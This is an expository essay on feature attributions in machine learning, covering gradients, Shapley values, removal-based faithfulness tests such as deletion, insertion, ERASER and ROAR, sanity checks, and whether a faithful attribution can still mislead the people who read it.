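# Whether a faithful feature attribution can still mislead its reader

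## What a feature attribution says and what makes it faithful

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of a model's input mattered to its output. A model is any rule that takes in values and returns a number, usually one that a computer has learned from data. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return the probability of default. A sentiment model takes the words of a film review and returns a number for how favourable the review is. The individual input values are called features, such as the applicant's income, a word in the review or a pixel in a photograph. Developers often display attributions for text and images as a heat map (or saliency map), where a stronger colour over a word or pixel means a higher score.

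People use attributions because most modern models are too large for anyone to follow step by step. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to trace an error to the feature that caused it. United States law requires something close to an attribution when a creditor refuses a loan. The creditor must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for writing these notices, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that scores groups of related features and names the highest-scoring groups. The notices have two purposes. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. This requires the reasons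 to be true of the model. The other is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve, which also requires applicants to draw the right lesson from the reasons.

### Three properties that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized research on language models for often confusing the two. To show how this confusion could cause serious harm, they gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of what the prediction is based on.

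Comprehensibility is how reliably people take from an explanation the information it contains and nothing more. Someone who reads the scores correctly but also draws a false conclusion about the model from them has still misunderstood the attribution.

Any of the three can occur without the other two. Guided backpropagation, a method that makes heat maps for image classifiers, is an example of plausibility alone. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) with random ones. The heat maps looked much the same afterwards. Such a heat map may convince a viewer, but it contains little information about what the classifier learned, and a viewer who treats it as a guide to the classifier's reasoning is inferring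 something it doesn't show.

Faithfulness alone is easy to get. A neural network is a long chain of functions, so writing out the whole chain would faithfully explain any output. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, raises this possibility and dismisses it because no human could use such an explanation. An explanation can also be comprehensible without being faithful. For example, a program could ignore the model, draw scores at random and print a table giving 0.9 to a comma and 0.05 to the word "excellent". Readers would understand from the table that the comma mattered most, but this would be false and few would believe it.

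There is recent evidence against relying on plausibility, tempting as it is because people can judge it by looking. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies explanation-guided learning, in which developers use explanations to steer a model's training. The study uses a setting with controlled shortcuts, which are cues that a model can exploit to get the answer without learning the task. Models whose explanations became more plausible did not necessarily rely less on the shortcuts, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

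### Three ways to score a feature

"How much a feature mattered" can mean several things, and each meaning has its own arithmetic. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, use a model small enough to work by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2^2$$

The input is $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$, so the output is $16 - 16 = 0$. What score should $x_2$ get?

**The gradient** is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For $x_2$ it equals $-2x_2$, which is −8 at this input, so raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.08. The gradient is accurate only near the input. Raising $x_2$ from 4 to 5 lowers the output by 9, not 8, and on some other curves the gap is far larger. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$. The curve is nearly flat at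 $x = 1$, so the gradient there is only 0.034, which makes the model's only feature look almost irrelevant.

**The effect of removing the feature** is the output with the feature present minus the output without it. Removing the highest-scored features is also a way to check an attribution, called a removal test. But a model with two inputs needs two numbers, so removing $x_2$ means replacing its value with another. Replacing it with 0 changes the output to 16, so the effect of $x_2$ is −16. Replacing it with 3.5 gives an effect of −3.75.

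Removing one feature at a time also fails when features interact. Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$, both features equal 1, and setting a feature to 0 represents removing it. Removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

**The Shapley value** avoids this double counting. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature absent and add them one by one. Note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, then average that change over all the orders in which the features could arrive. As a formula:

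$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any subset without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the $x_1 x_2$ model, the output rises by 1 only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in half the orders, so each gets ½. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with every feature absent.

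Absent features still need values. These come from a background distribution, often the data on which developers trained the model, and $v(S)$ is the average output over it. (There are competing versions of this step, but they agree when the features are independent, as they are here.)

In the earlier example, $x_1 - x_2^2$, suppose $m$ is the background mean of $x_1$ and $q$ is the background mean of $x_2^2$. The two features can be added in either order. If $x_2$ is added first, the average output moves from $m - q$ to $m - 16$. If it is added second, the average output moves from $16 - q$ to 0. The change is $q - 16$ both times, so that is the Shapley value of $x_2$. When $x_2$ ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the background, $q$ is 13 and the score is −3. When it ranges evenly from 2 to 8, $q$ is 28 and the score is +12.

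| Score for $x_2$ | Value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −8 | $x_2 = 4$ with a value very slightly higher (change per unit) |
| Shapley value, background 2 to 5 | −3 | $x_2 = 4$ with a random draw between 2 and 5 |
| Shapley value, background 2 to 8 | +12 | $x_2 = 4$ with a random draw between 2 and 8 |

All three numbers correctly describe the same model at the same input. Large values of $x_2$ reduce the output sharply, by 64 when $x_2 = 8$. In a population where such values are common, a 4 reduces the output less than average, so this input's $x_2$ contributes 12 points more than the average member's. In a population where no value exceeds 5, a 4 reduces the output more than average.

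Kumar and Chandran (2021) make the general point in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that Shapley values depend on the spread of the background as well as its centre. When $x_2$ ranges evenly from 2 to 6, the value 4 is exactly average, but its Shapley value is still about +1.3.

Someone who sees +12 might conclude that $x_2$ pushes the output up and raise $x_2$ to get a better score, but moving it from 4 to 5 takes the output from 0 to −9. Someone who sees −3 and lowers $x_2$ does get a better score, but only by luck, since the same reasoning failed for the first person on the same model. Vo and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value cannot guide a person who wants to change the prediction. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise says that Shapley values in general identify features with a strong effect on the output but don't show which direction to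 move them.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case. The model is $2 - (x - 1)^2$, and a person has $x = 1$, where the output is at its maximum of 2. The average output is 0, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. Someone hoping for a higher score might take the plus sign as encouragement to raise $x$, but any change to $x$ lowers the score. Kumar and colleagues trace the mistake to the comparison behind the number. Shapley values account for the gap between this output and the average output, and a person who wants to improve needs a different comparison.

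Camburu suspects that people find a weighted average over every subset of features hard to interpret, and that they may simply look at the size and the sign. If so, this misreading matters in practice, because people would act on the sign, which here depends on a choice of background that a bare list of scores does not show.

### Correct about what?

Whether the +12 score can be faithful and still mislead people depends on what the score is taken to mean, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution does not settle this by itself. Readers can use the same list of scores to predict how the output will change when each feature changes, to rank the features, or just to pick out the top few. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so we can judge it only against a definite claim.

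*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions (ways of changing the input) if its scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in those ways, since otherwise its response to them may mean little.

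In the example, replacing $x_2 = 4$ with random draws from 2 to 8 lowers the output by 12 on average, exactly as the score of +12 predicts. Raising $x_2$ by one lowers the output by 9, though a reader would expect a rise from the plus sign. Under the first condition, then, the score is faithful for random replacement but would be badly wrong as a claim about raising $x_2$ by one. The gradient is close for the one-unit increase but useless for random replacement.

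Even someone who knows the model completely has to choose what an attribution should measure. Camburu describes a sentiment model that checks a review for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order. It returns 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, and 0 if it finds none. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". But "nice" alone is enough to produce the 0.7, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of words would leave out "good". Camburu counts both explanations as true. The Shapley values reflect what the model would return if words were removed, while the smallest sufficient set reflects what it used on this sentence.

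This also happens outside toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically.

### The question

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people heat maps over sentences and asked how important they thought particular words were to the model. A footnote separates this from the question of faithfulness, noting that even if the attribution is entirely faithful, "discrepancies may still arise in how humans comprehend this information". Can a faithful attribution still mislead its reader? If so, does the fault lie with the score, its display, or what the reader wanted to know?

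Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be tested on the model alone, because human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the two also proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people attribute to it, which would make the reader's understanding part of the standard. Sarpong and Commey argue that different methods answer different questions, so whoever publishes the scores should also publish the assumptions behind them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) faults the score itself, because a feature that is logically irrelevant to a prediction can have the largest exact Shapley value. Vo and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can lead people to harm themselves, and would give them a recommended change along with the prediction it would produce. Schuff and colleagues attribute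 part of the problem to perception, since superficial properties such as a word's length alter how important it seems, and they look for displays that distort this perception less.

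## The case for testing attributions against the model and not against people

Jacovi and Goldberg's main argument is that anyone who could tell whether an attribution is faithful would already have to understand how the model reached its output, and so would not need the attribution. People who approve of a heat map are comparing the coloured words with the reasons they would have given themselves, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude people's opinions of an explanation, labels written by people, and the performance of people who work with the explanation.

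Researchers often test an attribution by asking annotators to mark the words that justify the correct answer, then counting how many of those words the attribution picks out. But when a model is wrong, for example by classifying a favourable review as hostile, a faithful attribution should point to whichever words caused the mistake. The annotators had no reason to mark those words, so the attribution gets a low score even though it is faithful.

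User performance is not a reliable test of an attribution, even though it measures what people do instead of what they like. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that displays a heat map over a text along with the model's output. The system highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find the highlighted words convincing and the highlighted punctuation absurd, so they perform better with the system than without it, even though the heat maps contain no information about how the model works.

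A real program could make its heat maps messier whenever the model was wrong only if it could already tell which outputs were correct. But a weaker pattern could arise by accident, with a method's heat maps happening to look messier when the model was likely to be wrong. Users would then do better with the heat maps even if the scores didn't reflect how the model worked. In that case, they would learn when to trust the output but form false beliefs about why the model produced it.

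### Why a convincing explanation is a poor target

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) extends the argument to how researchers choose and tune methods for explainable AI (XAI). The use of plausibility as a criterion, which the paper criticizes, is common. In a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods, 181 included some quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

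The paper compares an explanation method to a telescope or a microscope. An attribution should be checked against the model, just as a telescope is checked against the sky. In one example, a heat map highlights a flower in a photograph that the model has classified as a bee. The heat map scores badly for plausibility because no person would identify a bee by a flower, but a developer would want to see it.

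The paper also argues that plausibility and faithfulness are statistically independent once the explanation is fixed, because plausibility compares the explanation with human knowledge and faithfulness compares it with the model. Across many explanations, however, the two could still rise together, for instance if the model had learned to use the same cues as people. Nobody could find that out without measuring faithfulness separately, so the case for testing against the model still holds.

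The paper also warns about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which it calls misleading explanations. In data from an earlier study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours from 25 scans, with a model's suggestion and a heat map to help them. They rated the heat map's plausibility at 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the model, and at 3.82 when it didn't. The paper interprets this as a sign that plausible heat maps make doctors accept a model's suggestions. But agreeing with the model may also have led doctors to give higher ratings, because they were rating how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement, and a doctor who already agreed with the model would tend to say that it did.

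A comparison of 16 attribution methods on a similar task gives more direct support. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly arithmetic, because a method that makes all its heat maps more convincing also does so for wrong predictions. But a developer who picks a method for its plausibility gets this same effect. The paper also proves a limit on what such persuasion can achieve. In the simplest case, people accept the model's answer with probability $p$ whether or not it is correct, and otherwise use their own judgement. If the model's accuracy is $A$ and theirs is $H$, the combined accuracy is $pA + (1-p)H$. This is a weighted average of $A$ and $H$, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two.

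### What any test has to assume

If people can't supply the standard for judging an attribution, the standard has to come from the model, but nobody can read a large model's reasoning directly. Researchers had devised tests to get around this, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that those tests rest on three assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method fails if its explanation changes when the input and output barely change. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. This assumption allows researchers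 to test a heat map by deleting words.

Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, the model $x_1$ OR $x_2$ returns 1 if at least one of its two features is present and 0 otherwise. One program could check $x_1$ first and stop if it is present, while another could start with $x_2$. The two programs agree on every input, but when both features are present, they reach the answer through different features, which the model assumption rules out.

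Jacovi and Goldberg's larger complaint is about how researchers used the tests. Many papers concluded that a method was unfaithful because they found a case where it failed. But an explanation simplifies the model, so it has to lose information, and it will always differ from what the model did on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough in one region of the input space. They left the exact measures for others to work out.

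### Tests that remove features

Most of the measures in use are removal tests. The deletion test ranks the features by their scores, replaces them one after another with some neutral value, starting from the top, and records the model's probability for its original answer at each step. If the ranking is good, the probability should collapse early. The insertion test starts from an input with everything replaced and restores the features in the same order, so the probability should climb early. Write $x_{-k}$ for the input without its $k$ highest-scored features and $x_{+k}$ for the input with only those features. Over $K$ steps, the areas under the two curves are roughly

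$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_{+k})$$

According to *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), a good attribution has a deletion score near 0 and an insertion score near 1.

Researchers still treat insertion and deletion curves as close to the meaning of "faithful". *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faithful attribution, for models that read images and text, as a ranking where removing the top items makes the likelihood of the model's response drop faster. On one benchmark, with only image patches removed, the paper's method scored 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion, while the best of seven rival methods scored 0.563 and 0.384.

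For text, the usual pair of measures comes from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. If $r$ is the set of highest-scored words and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's output should fall when the important words are removed, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to maintain it. Both scores depend on how many words count as important, so researchers average over several cut-offs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses 10 to 50 per cent in steps of ten.

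Camburu's sentiment model returned 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice" because of "nice" alone. An attribution that names only "nice" has perfect sufficiency, since that word by itself still gives 0.7. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.1, because without "nice" the model uses "good" and returns 0.6. Adding "good" to the attribution raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, even though "good" played no part in the original output.

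### When either feature is enough

In the extreme case of an OR model with both features present, the output is 1, and removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves it at 1 because the other is still there. Measured by single removals, neither feature matters, even though removing both would change the output to 0.

The Shapley values are different. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½, the same scores as in the AND model, $x_1 x_2$. The tests give the following results on this one pair of scores, whichever way the tie between the features is broken.

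| | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0 (worst) | 1 (best) |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 0 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| Deletion score | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Insertion score | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley values are exact in both columns, so the differences come from the models. A deletion score of 2/3 is the best possible for any ranking on the OR model. A raw test score therefore means little without the scores of other rankings on the same model and input.

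Even that comparison can fail. Suppose the model also receives a feature $x_3$ and ignores it. An attribution that ranks $x_3$ first has a comprehensiveness of 0, just like one that ranks $x_1$ first. Sufficiency distinguishes them, since $x_1$ alone gives an output of 1 and $x_3$ alone gives 0. The full deletion curve also helps, because it stays at 1 for longer if $x_3$ is deleted before one of the other features. Ordinary text and photographs contain many features that can substitute for one another. For example, a reviewer who calls a film "superb" will probably praise it again two lines later.

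### Removal makes unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey resembles nothing in an image classifier's training data. If the classifier fails on it, the missing pixels may have been important, or the classifier may have no sensible response to such a picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information, but the original classifier could not use it.

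Their remedy is to remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored fraction of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, several times over to even out chance.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

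A test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones on top. Removing features in that order without retraining the model still made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking on three image collections, at every level of removal. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Two other methods did far better than random. Both use gradients from many noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

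Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that the attribution describes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows how much this matters with a two-feature example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, and let the correct label always equal $x_1$. Some models rely on $x_1$ and others on $x_2$, and a faithful attribution ranks the feature that the model relies on first. For a model that relies on $x_2$, ROAR removes $x_2$, and the retrained model predicts the label from $x_1$ with perfect accuracy, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. A fixed list that ranks $x_1$ first for every model gets a better score, because ROAR then always removes $x_1$ and the retrained model does no better than chance, even though the list contains no information about the model.

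The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heat map, so it cannot add information about the model. It improved the average ROAR result in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur, and in 76 or 78 of 81 for a later variant of the test called ROAD. Blurring probably helps because it changes the shape of what gets removed. On a collection of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained model with 71 per cent accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28 per cent. Scattered pixels are easier to infer from their neighbours than a whole missing part such as the head.

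This also casts doubt on the two methods that won the original experiment, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. The two methods' lead may therefore come partly from the shape of their heat maps.

Tests that don't retrain the model have a different weakness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped text classifiers in a program that detects when words are missing from the input and then changes the model's confidence. Predictions and explanations for complete reviews did not change, but comprehensiveness for one attribution method rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of the best real method on an unwrapped model. This shows that the scores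 depend on how a model treats damaged text, which may have little to do with how it treats the text that people want explained. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because an ordinary model contains no such program.

### Randomizing the model instead

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) damaged the model and left the image unchanged. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heat map each time. They compared each new map with the original map, using measures that included the rank correlation between the two sets of pixel scores. In a second test, they trained a network to memorize shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

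Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes importance from the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided backpropagation did not, and its heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model or training.

Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heat map, but the rank correlation of the signed scores had fallen to about zero almost at once. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image, so the bird's shape shows up whatever the gradient is. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a heat map from an untrained network for one from a trained network. This is some of the best evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's position, because visual inspection and rank correlation led to different conclusions.

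The test is useful mainly for rejecting methods. A method can pass without explaining the model. For example, a program that turned the weights into coloured dots by an arbitrary rule would pass because it would produce a new pattern for every model. Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When the pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomizes the weights. Guided backpropagation may therefore carry more information about a model than the original experiment suggested, at least on some tasks.

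### The replacement decides the verdict

In the model $x_1 - x_2^2$, the effect of removing $x_2$ was −16 or −3.75, depending on the replacement. The choice of replacement can also favour one attribution method over another. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because the pixel doesn't differ from the reference. A deletion test that paints pixels black will also find that these pixels have no effect, because painting them black changes nothing. If the model recognizes a penguin by its black back, neither the method nor the test will detect that the back matters.

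Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured the effect of this choice on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their test keeps the fifth of the words with the highest attribution scores and removes the rest, then repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attribution beats. They ran the test with two removal methods, deletion and infilling, which replaces the removed words with words from other texts in the dataset.

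In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text at 0.50. The attribution picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79 per cent, of the signal. They beat 46 of the 50 random selections, a win rate of 92 per cent. With infilling instead of deletion, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score drops to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68 per cent.

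The largest gap appeared when Meta's Llama 3.2 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Under deletion, attributions based on attention (the weights that a language model gives to earlier words as it processes a text) had a win rate of 86.4 per cent, close to the 83.7 per cent for attributions based on gradients. Under infilling, the rate for gradients barely changed, at 83.4 per cent, while attention fell to 42.6 per cent, worse than chance. A researcher who used only deletion would therefore have slightly preferred a method that infilling would have led them to reject.

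Such reversals were a minority: for attention, changing the removal method changed whether there was any evidence of faithfulness in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but for most models infilling did so on long film reviews, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very little that reads like language. In a small check on GPT-2, an older model, attention's win rate was 59.8 per cent with deletion but only about 13 per cent when words were covered with a placeholder.

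The comparison with random words mattered just as much. In 18 of 56 deletion experiments the attribution did worse than chance, mostly because gradients gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. A raw comprehensiveness score would not show this, because removing almost any text hurts the output. Basu and Chakraborty tested ten larger models, removing steps of reasoning instead of words, and measured both comprehensiveness and the win rate, which is the share of random selections that the selected steps beat. The two measures disagreed in 44 per cent of 120 cases, and in nearly all of those comprehensiveness was the more favourable measure. In one case comprehensiveness was 0.95 out of a possible 1, although the win rate was only 19 per cent.

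Their data are also relevant to the argument about plausibility. They compared the win rate with the overlap between the attribution and the words people had marked as reasons, using about 400 examples for each of three models. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With samples of that size, they could have missed a correlation under about 0.14, but one that weak would be useless for telling faithful attributions from unfaithful ones.

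### Nobody has the answer key

When two tests disagree, it would help to have attributions whose faithfulness is already known. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) names the lack of such ground truth as a main obstacle to comparing tests. It also cites the most encouraging result for removal tests, an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency picked out the faithful explanation better than other measures did. But outperforming other measures doesn't make these two reliable, and the same paper notes that both suffer from unfamiliar inputs.

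Faithfulness measures have mostly done badly in later checks on language models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and tested whether existing measures could tell them apart. On four tasks, all the measures often failed to beat random guessing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that an outside criterion had already ranked for faithfulness. A measure based on deleting the model's written reasoning clearly separated the two but ranked them in the wrong order. Both results concern explanations in words, so they don't carry over directly to feature attributions. But tests of feature attributions use much the same removal step as the measure that failed in the second paper.

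For images, *EvalAttAI* (2023) cites reports that methods that do well on deletion do badly on insertion, and vice versa. It suggests that the two may not measure the same thing. The OR and AND models give a reason to expect this. Deletion rewards finding features that are necessary for the output, and insertion rewards finding features that are sufficient for it. These can be different features, and an attribution could correctly report either.

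Faithfulness tests can also compare methods unfairly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a test may penalize a method because its scores lead the test to remove more or less of the input, and proposes a correction for the amount of information lost. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) produces attributions by directly optimizing the insertion and deletion curves, but acknowledges earlier work showing that such curves are sensitive to the test's settings. Once researchers build attributions to do well on a test, a good result on that test is weaker evidence of anything else.

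*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping criticism, arguing that large language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, which undermines the model assumption. Removing a comma can change the answer, which undermines the prediction assumption. A model may also fall back on what it learned in training. It can keep predicting a review's sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is gone, or refuse to answer because the damaged text looks strange.

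Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss the explanations that language models write about themselves, and some of their objections are stronger than others when applied to tests of attributions. Random variation between runs is manageable because one can keep a single response fixed and measure how its likelihood changes, as Yuan and colleagues do. The model's reliance on background knowledge is harder to deal with. If the answer stays the same after the highlighted words are removed, the attribution may have been wrong, or the model may have used the words when it had them and reached the answer another way when it didn't. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that one could read the unchanged answer as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of faithfulness measures as an open problem, and the experiments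 support that description.

### Agreement and validity

One response to these difficulties is to put the conditions of the test into the definition, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does by tying faithfulness to a stated set of interventions. Its first condition, agreement, has a simple formula:

$$\bigl|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell\bigr| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's output after an intervention, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change predicted from the attribution's scores alone, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Older methods can fail either condition. A gradient can fail the first, agreement, because it describes tiny changes and people usually want to know about large ones. Replacing words with zeros or random tokens violates validity.

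The OR model shows what agreement requires. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Suppose we predict the effect of removing both features by adding their scores.

| Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Predicted drops | Actual drops | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (single removals) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ (Shapley values) | ½, ½, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ |
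| ⅓ and ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅔ | 0, 0, 1 | ⅓ |

No pair of scores has a smaller maximum error than the pair in the last row. If neither score is larger than some number $t$, their sum is at most $2t$, so the prediction for removing both is off by at least $1 - 2t$. For that error to be no larger than $t$, $t$ must be at least ⅓. The scores 0 and 0 are perfectly faithful to single removals and the Shapley values to removing everything, but no pair is perfectly faithful to both. The definition measures faithfulness by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked, and it requires anyone who publishes a measurement to say which interventions it covers.

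Validity requires changes to the model. The developers trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to restore words hidden by a special mask token, which covered anything from none to all of the words in a text. Masking a word afterwards therefore gives the model a kind of input that was common in its training. This deals with the grey photograph problem, but it doesn't make the mask the one correct way to represent a missing word. A model trained to fill gaps may infer a hidden word from its neighbours, in which case hiding the word will have little effect, even if the model relies on it heavily when it is visible.

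Most existing models were not trained on damaged inputs, and adding that training later changes the model being tested. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection to F-Fidelity, a method that adapts a model to damaged inputs before testing it. They argue that it shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle such inputs, but an auditor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model people actually use.

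### What a good score establishes

On the sentence-pair task, the words highlighted by attention in the Qwen 2.5 model preserved more of the prediction than about 77 per cent of random selections did, whether the other words were deleted or infilled. In four cases where a gradient had ranked "a" above the adjectives that carried the sentiment, deletion and infilling both gave a win rate of zero. When an attribution beats chance under both kinds of replacement, that is good evidence that it has found features that influence the output.

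Deletion and insertion curves are much weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because they depend only on the order of the features. If one attribution gives three words scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and another gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the curves are identical. Yet a reader would conclude from the first that a single word decided the output, and from the second that all three counted about equally. A score's sign matters only through its effect on the ranking. A definition of faithfulness based on agreement is stricter because it tests the predicted size and direction of a change, but only for the interventions it lists.

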